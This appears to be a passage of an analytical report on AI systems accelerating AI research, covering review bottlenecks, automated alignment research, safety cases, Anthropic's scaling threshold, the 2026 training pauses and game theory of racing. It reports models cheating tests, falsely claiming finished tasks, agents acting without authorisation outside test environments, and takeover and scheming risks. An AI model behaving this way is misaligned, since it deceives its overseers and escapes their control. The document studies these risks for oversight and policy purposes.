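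METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Ball replies that companies also use enormous amounts of compute to run their models, and that much of what people call AI research now consists of models writing code, designing experiments and generating data. This does not contradict METR. If Anthropic ran ten times as many agents and its research sped up, METR could correctly credit AI and the critics could correctly credit spending. The difference between these explanations matters more for predictions, because an acceleration that depends on buying more hardware will slow down when spending on hardware slows.

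METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will get better at choosing research goals as quickly as it got better at carrying them out, and METR's evidence is mostly about carrying them out.

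### How much faster the researchers may be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where their labour *L* and their experimental compute *C* matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to √(*LC*). Tripling that progress with the same *C* therefore takes nine times as much *L*.

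Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of two to three, so labour has to rise four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. The estimate is sensitive to her assumptions. For example, if researchers also had twice the experimental compute that the old trend would have given them, the ninefold increase would fall to 4.5 times.

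She notes that Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. That figure came from informal emoji polls of staff, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for a training run, and all ten may fail.

Even with a much smaller speed-up, reviewers would have to work faster by the same amount to keep reading the same share of the work, and they would have less time for each new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. A model like these can help staff build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

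### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks the debate about recursive self-improvement mixes up weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball says no technology has ever done this. Even people don't qualify, since they pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them.

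He considers METR's assessment very good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He opposes letting AI develop its successors with little or no practical human oversight, but he also opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because every leading company's safety plans depend on AI for monitoring, security and alignment research.

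The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful for deciding what to ban, but it does not determine whether people can oversee the work. Suppose the coding-assistant company's staff decide that the next version should handle databases better, and the assistant writes the code and the training examples. This is weak recursion. The staff chose the goal and can stop the work at any step, but they oversee the result only if they can also judge what the assistant wrote. If they approve most of it unread, they have little more oversight than under strong recursion, where they might still be able to shut the system down.

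Weak recursion could also turn into strong recursion without anyone deciding that it should. At first the assistant suggests ten experiments and the staff choose one. After a year in which its first suggestion was usually the best, they may just accept the first one. Ball wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and the company would need a way to check this, such as tracking how often its staff overrule the assistant and whether they were right to.

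A fault in an AI system can pass into its successor, as the instruction to skip certificate checks did. His railway example leaves out this difference too, since a defect in a locomotive does not reappear in the track it helps to lay.

### How many faults get past the reviewers

Suppose the company's assistant makes 1,000 changes a week to the code and data used to build its successor, and 10 of them contain a serious fault. Staff have time to read 200, chosen at random, and catch 80 per cent of the faults in what they read. On average they read 2 of the faulty changes and catch 1.6, so 8.4 faulty changes a week get through.

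| Arrangement | Serious faults made | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read 200 of 1,000 changes | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Staff read 200 of 2,000 changes | 20 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| An AI reviewer reads all 1,000 changes | 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

When the assistant's output doubles, the faults that get through more than double, because the staff catch no more than before. With twice as many reviewers, the staff could read 400 of the 2,000 changes, but 16.8 faults would still get through, double the original 8.4. To get back to 8.4, they would have to read 1,450 changes, more than seven times as many as they read at first. If output grew more than 4.2-fold, they couldn't get back to 8.4 even by reading every change, because they miss a fifth of the faults in the changes they read.

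Reviewers can catch more faults by choosing which changes to read. If they could pick out the 200 riskiest changes, and these contained half of the faults, they would catch 4 of the original 10 instead of 1.6. This works best when reviewers can tell that a change is risky before reading it, for instance because it affects passwords or customer records.

The AI reviewer in the last row reads all 1,000 changes but shares a blind spot with the assistant that wrote them, so it misses 3 of the 10 faults entirely. It catches 90 per cent of the other 7, or 6.3, and lets 3.7 through in total. A company that relied on human review alone would let more than twice as many through. However, a better reviewer with the same blind spot would still miss at least 3, and earlier evidence suggests that more capable models may make mistakes that are more alike.

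The remaining faults are also less varied, because about four in five come from the blind spot. After a year there would be about 156 of these blind-spot faults. If the company trains the next assistant on changes that passed review, the training data will include them.

Which changes the staff should read therefore depends on what the AI reviewer does. If they read only the changes it flags, they will never see any of the 3.7 faults it missed. If they instead read 200 randomly chosen changes that it passed, they will catch only about 0.6 more faults each week, but they may also discover that the blind spot exists.

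All these figures hold only if the staff's catch rate stays at 80 per cent. The staff could estimate that rate by planting faults, but faults that people plant may be easier to find than the ones an AI system makes.

### Work whose errors reviewers cannot readily detect

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the catch rate could be very low for alignment research. Their argument does not rely on AI systems scheming (secretly pursuing hidden goals) or sabotaging the research.

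In one plan, agent *N* and human researchers study how to align agent *N* + 1. They produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that agent *N* + 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the agent, which then helps to assess agent *N* + 2. People do less of the work with each generation. The plan fails in a particularly dangerous way if an assessment is convincing but wrong.

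Some research tasks are crisp, meaning experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, as when checking a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, with no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but people systematically misjudge others. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many tasks that people systematically misjudge. Researchers can't safely put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and then decide how far the result applies.

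People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to find, for several reasons:

- Training rewards the agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
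- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
- Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same errors.
- The agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and may not notice how the results depend on one another.
- Solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

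The first reason undermines the review-load example. If training on the staff's approvals gradually cut their catch rate from 80 to 40 per cent, 9.2 faults a week would get through instead of 8.4. The staff would notice fewer faults in what they read, and might conclude that the assistant was improving.

Tests already provide some evidence of the behaviour that worries Bowkis and colleagues. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily at present. They predict that the errors will become harder to catch, but they have not measured how AI and human researchers compare.

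### When ten good papers are not ten pieces of evidence

An assessment can also be wrong even when each study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support the view that agent *N* + 1 is not scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is initially a 50 per cent chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper is certain to give a reassuring result if the agent is not scheming, and has a 50 per cent chance of doing so if it is. If the papers are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten reassuring results, so ten such results would reduce the chance that the agent is scheming to about 0.1 per cent.

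Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every paper is reassuring whatever the agent is like. A scheming agent then gets ten reassuring results with probability

0.9 × (1/1024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the agent is scheming is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9.2 per cent. That is about 90 times the first estimate, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption would bring it down only to 9.1 per cent. A single study that tested the assumption would be worth more than all of them.

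In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes, as when experiments and a better theory led physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this process, because developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument applies most clearly to failures that nobody can reverse. The coding-assistant company can still learn from a bad release if the release harms only a test copy of the code, and most of the company's early errors may be of that kind.

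Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make agents reliable at this work, and neither is ready. One is to train them on a related task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design a better one. But an agent trained only on existing tests may also learn their flaws, and the developers can't easily tell whether the new test is better.

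The other is scalable oversight, such as splitting a hard question into easier ones. Some of the easier questions would still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the real agent. Somebody then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle answers with linked errors well.

Their research suggestions include experiments a company could start now. It could have an agent hide errors in research papers, then see which errors reviewers find with AI help. Or it could give non-experts and an AI assistant a problem that experts can judge, then compare their verdict with the experts'.

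### Automating the checkable work first

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for cautiously automating alignment research. If AI speeds up capabilities research, alignment researchers working without AI may be far too slow to keep up. He is more optimistic about automating empirical research, such as experiments on models, than conceptual research, such as deciding whether results on today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Developers could automate empirical research first, then use its results, such as better tools for examining a model's reasoning, to judge AI's conceptual work. He accepts that this could fail because of scheming by the AI, poor evaluation or lack of time.

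The 2026 study in which AI agents partly repaired ten known alignment failures is good evidence for the first stage but not for the second, in which agents would help decide what to measure.

Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that the two stages can be separated so neatly. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the results. Each choice looks minor, but together they can determine whether the experiment is meaningful. A company that follows Carlsmith's plan should therefore have people check some of these choices in detail, even when the code runs and the statistics are correct.

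### The last human decision

Conitzer has a more basic objection to automating all of alignment research. Once people start a self-improving process with an automated researcher in charge of alignment and take no further part, the combined system is either aligned or it isn't, so building the researcher is "the last bit of alignment work we do". He doubts that people can do this work well while they still lack a clear idea of what might go wrong. He allows a possible exception if the system could faithfully simulate people and consult the simulations, but nobody can do that at present.

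He adds that in the past two years, leading models have failed in ways he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. People who had withdrawn from the process could not have responded to these failures. If companies start such a process anyway, he thinks some automated alignment work is better than none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

A supporter of Carlsmith's plan can accept all of this and still keep people involved by having the company stop after each generation and decide again whether to continue. No single decision then has to be the last. Conitzer replies that people may not be able to contribute much at those stops, because the process is too fast or the questions are too hard. He compares this to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have useful opinions about dinner, but it can't help with this choice, even if its owner sincerely wants to know.

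People are not yet in that position with the systems METR studied, since they still make the most important contributions themselves. How long they avoid it depends partly on how they use the stops. A team that spends each stop approving the assistant's plan for the next generation will learn little about whether it could still find a fault in that plan. It would learn more by sometimes writing its own plan first and working out why the two differed.

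## Deciding whether to go ahead

Suppose the coding-assistant company does stop after each generation. Its logs are clean, its reviewers catch most of the current assistant's faults, and the off switch works. The staff still have to decide whether to train the next version, but all this evidence is about the current one.

They also need evidence about the successor. They can gather some of it before the successor exists, for instance by training a small model in the same way or forecasting which new capabilities the successor will have. They also need a stopping rule set in advance and a way to undo the change if they turn out to be wrong.

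The staff have to set the stopping rule first, because a company that has spent months and a lot of money on a successor will want to accept it. Suppose they agree to stop unless their reviewers find at least 75 of 100 faults that the successor has hidden in code. If the reviewers' true rate is only 70 per cent, they still have about a 16 per cent chance of reaching 75 by luck. If the staff allow three attempts with new faults each time, the chance rises to about 41 per cent. Extra attempts can happen without any dishonesty, because after a score of 72 somebody can usually argue that a few of the faults were unfair and that the test should be run again.

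The rule should cover the start of training as well as release, because a model that uses tools can do harm while developers are still training or testing it.

### What the company can take back

Going back to the old version undoes only some of what a successor has done.

| What changed | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's weights | Restore the saved version | Copies of the new weights elsewhere |
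| Its access to other systems | Withdraw its passwords and permissions | Access that nobody knew it had |
| Customers' systems and data | Restore backups, if there are any | Leaked data and lost work |
| Published results | Retract them | Other people's knowledge of them |
| Rivals' plans | Very little | Faster development elsewhere |

A release's effect on rivals is easy to overlook. If a competitor speeds up its own training in response, it is unlikely to slow down again just because the company withdraws the product.

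A small change in how much the company can reverse may settle the decision. Let a good successor be worth 1, a bad one that the staff reverse in time cost 2, and a bad one that does permanent damage cost 100. If the successor has a 5 per cent chance of being bad and the staff would reverse 90 per cent of bad successors in time, the expected value of going ahead is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.36.

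If they reverse only 80 per cent in time, the expected value is −0.13, even though the successor is just as likely to be good. A faster or more capable successor may leave them less time to act, so the share they can reverse may fall with each generation. People outside the company, who have no say in the decision, may also suffer much of the permanent damage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction. For threats that arise when its own staff use its models, Anthropic argues separately for reversible and irreversible ones that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It is less confident about preventing harm from pervasive, undetected misalignment, though it thinks severe misalignment of that kind is very unlikely. In its safety policy, Anthropic says that irreversible sabotage by a model would generally have to go unnoticed. That seems right for a fault planted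 in a successor's training, which staff could remove if they found it, but not for a leak of customers' data.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a single document used to make a decision about a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. They assume the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues mostly discuss deployment but note that safety cases could also help developers decide whether to begin a training run.

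In their sketch of a case for a current system, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Testing alone could never establish that, because the upper limit on the risk is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so it would take about 30 million years of clean operation. The sketch relies instead on an inability argument, that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. The argument allows for some progress, including a year of better prompts and tools, after which the developer has to write a new case.

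An inability argument therefore can't justify building a successor, because the purpose of an improvement is to make the system able to do more.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. They point out that a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A proper safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired. Before adopting a new model architecture to improve performance, for example, an AI company could ask whether the change would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Without such steps, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety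 cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly think they do.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede further frontier reinforcement-learning runs. The decision would then come before the successor exists, which partly answers the criticism. But Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing safety cases by stage, such as by writing a separate one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A case for a single reinforcement-learning run could have the same weakness.

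The case for going ahead would also have to rest on different evidence, because nobody can test the finished model before the run. The developer can point to smaller runs, earlier models, the containment around the run and the results that would make it stop the run. If the case rests mostly on containment, it supports only the claim that the run is safe to attempt, and the developer will need another case before using the resulting model.

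### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

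For the second, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. It compares the rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, also has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

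At twice the normal rate, one year brings two years' progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective increase is ninefold over one year and 81-fold over two.

Anthropic's view of whether it had met the threshold changed within weeks. Its August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, which in Anthropic's example would mean a 76-fold increase, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

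*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents for Anthropic's share offering. In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past. Four days later Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

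These statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other about a trend. Judging by expectation also makes sense, because test scores reflect research done months earlier, and a company that waited for them would decide late. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because they don't know which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR lists forecasts among the material the company redacted. Anthropic has promised further reports.

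Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to work and does not require it to stop training. The company plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from people and from AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- make its own search for jailbreaks better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them;
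- publish its findings, with at least one external reviewer.

Some of this was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it completed its goal for jailbreak searches, which concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models, or their stolen weights, would not make it much easier for anyone, including its own chief executive, to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. The argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

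An earlier version of the policy was firmer. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had promised to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe, but dropped the promise partly because its rivals might carry on. Anthropic gives the same reason in the new policy, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

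The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the resulting policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He thinks the parts most likely to matter are the regular risk reports, the published roadmap, and the points at which senior leaders and the board can veto a big advance. He adds that if Anthropic is right about what safety requires, anything less would presumably be insufficient. Anthropic could agree and still maintain that pausing unilaterally would be worse.

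### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions outside their test environments. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped using some of its training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

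The incidents also led more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

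In September OpenAI stopped a training run after another incident and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. This most recent delay did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also assessing whether significant new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training, the kind of early step that Feakins and colleagues find missing from AI safety cases.

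Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it gives up almost half its lead. If it is progressing at twice its old pace, it also loses as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks.

Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise is weaker than a stopping rule because it depends on the company's leaders changing their minds when they have most to lose by doing so.

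He also proposes a law requiring developers to assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block training as well as release.

These rules and proposals differ in whether control over the present model is enough to justify the next step.

| Rule or proposal | What allows the next step | Is control of the present system enough? |
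|---|---|---|
| US reactor rules | A written evaluation of the change, and sometimes a licence amendment | No |
| Anthropic's policy at its threshold | The company's judgement, alongside more monitoring and reporting | Left to the company |
| The pauses of August and September | Better monitoring and containment | Largely, going by the companies' stated reasons |
| OpenAI's proposal | A safety case before the training run | No |
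| Amodei's proposed law | A risk assessment that a regulator can reject | No |

In the pauses, developers came closest to inferring that they could improve a system safely because they could oversee it. They had lost control of what some agents were doing, worked to regain it, and made success the condition for resuming training. Better containment makes a training run safer, but developers learn little from it about how the resulting model will behave once they give it more access.

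### How much to slow down

Paul Christiano argued earlier that AI help with design adds little difficulty once people have solved control. He now thinks developers should probably slow down immediately, and he argued for this in three public lectures in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin introduce and reproduce. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

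He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, meaning that people could no longer stop them. He puts the chance at about even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He stresses that such numbers are not based on a model or a comparable past event.

His reasons concern speed and control. He expects that within a year or two AI will start automating AI research and make progress much faster. Training produces models that seek high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of the available fixes is reliable yet. So by his own account, the condition in his earlier claim, that people can control the systems of year *N*, is not met.

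Christiano wants developers to slow down now so that they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. Delays in stopping matter more as progress gets faster. If companies and governments need six months to agree on a halt and verify it, and the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI will advance as much in that time as it used to in a year.

One argument for continuing is that a month's delay later may be worth more than a month now, because better AI researchers could then help with safety. But developers can use the later month only if they are able to stop when it comes, and Christiano wants the present delay mostly to prepare for that.

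The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies, wants governments to press AI companies harder. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He wants binding, independent oversight and opposes any law that would shield the companies from liability. He also wants countries to invest in technology for verifying how other countries use their computing hardware, which could support a future agreement between the United States and China.

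Dean Ball is closer to this position than his opposition to a ban suggests. In Hyperdimensional, he accepts that AI help with AI research could greatly raise the risks in areas such as cryptography and chemistry within about a year. He supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, disclosure of incidents, including harmless ones, and audits of safety practices. But he argues that the same skills could lead to new materials and medicines, and that when a system finds a hole in software, an enemy might already know about it.

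Ball's last point is weaker when applied to a successor's faults, which don't exist until someone builds it. But his wider objection to a ban is hard to get around, because a limit on recursive self-improvement could cover almost everything AI companies do or almost nothing, depending on how regulators define it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has begun to work on that problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations seem a more promising basis for rules than the amount of AI help. An assistant that drafts 10,000 training examples for staff to check may need fewer safeguards than one that writes a single change to its own evaluator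 and installs it overnight.

### A list of conditions

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group tried to specify when it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement, and its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but they filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

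Conitzer says they ended up with many conditions and no shared idea of what the conditions were for. Some were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others were much more demanding, such as deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think it was a joke.

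He believes people disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, it might produce a much stronger version of present AI that still acts mainly through computers, AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking people can't follow at all. Better computer security would help a good deal with the first kind of AI and perhaps hardly at all with the last.

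The group was not representative, since most people at the event already thought recursive self-improvement was a bad idea. Even so, the group's difficulty matters for anyone who wants a stopping rule. The coding-assistant company can write a rule about faults in code because its staff roughly agree on what would go wrong. Without that agreement, a long list of conditions may look thorough but leave out the one that matters.

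### When going ahead is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Some people at the event compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others, including Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer tests the comparison with a simple game.

Two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other, but it causes expected damage *r* to both. If the damage from two projects adds up, one player's payoffs are:

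| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back | −*r* | 0 |

In both columns, starting gives a player 1 − *r* more than holding back. A player should therefore start if *r* is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1, whatever the other player does.

| Risk *r* | Both start | Start alone | Hold back alone | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
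| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither starts |

Only the middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When damage adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if *r* is between 1/2 and 1. People who think the risk is much larger than the benefit are describing the last row, where starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player.

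But the damage from two projects may not add up. If recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, a second project makes things no worse. Each player then gets 1 − *r* when both start. With *r* = 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back and −3/2 if not. Each player does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to hold back or for both to start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

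Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour is going to light them anyway, the other loses nothing more by doing so too. He thinks they might get into this position gradually, if they had always lit small candles and then only large ones were available. AI companies may similarly expect everyone to go ahead because everyone did so when the systems were weaker.

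He suspects the truth lies between the two extremes. If a second project adds a share *k* of the damage the first one does, both players get 1 − (1 + *k*)*r* when both start. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 1/(1 + *k*) and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 1/*k*. If *k* is one half, those ranges are 2/3 to 1 and 1 to 2, and above 2 neither player should start. As *k* approaches zero, the range for the Prisoner's Dilemma shrinks to nothing.

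The two games have different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back is not enough, because each player gains by breaking it. With *r* = 3/4 and damage that adds up, a law would need to impose a penalty of more than 1/4 on a player who starts. In a Stag Hunt, reliable information about what the other player is doing can be enough. If damage doesn't add up, a player should hold back when the chance that the other will too is above 1/*r*, which is two-thirds when *r* is 3/2. Technology for verifying what rivals do with their hardware could raise a player's confidence above that level without any penalty.

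As Conitzer points out, real companies don't face a single button, although they could make the decision sharper by defining a red line. They also disagree about *r*. Suppose one company puts it at 1/4 and the other at 3/2. The first will start. By its own estimate, the second then gets −3/2 if it holds back. Following gets it −1/2 if the damage from the two projects doesn't add up, and −2 if it does. The argument that rivals will go ahead anyway therefore justifies joining them only if another project would add little to the danger.
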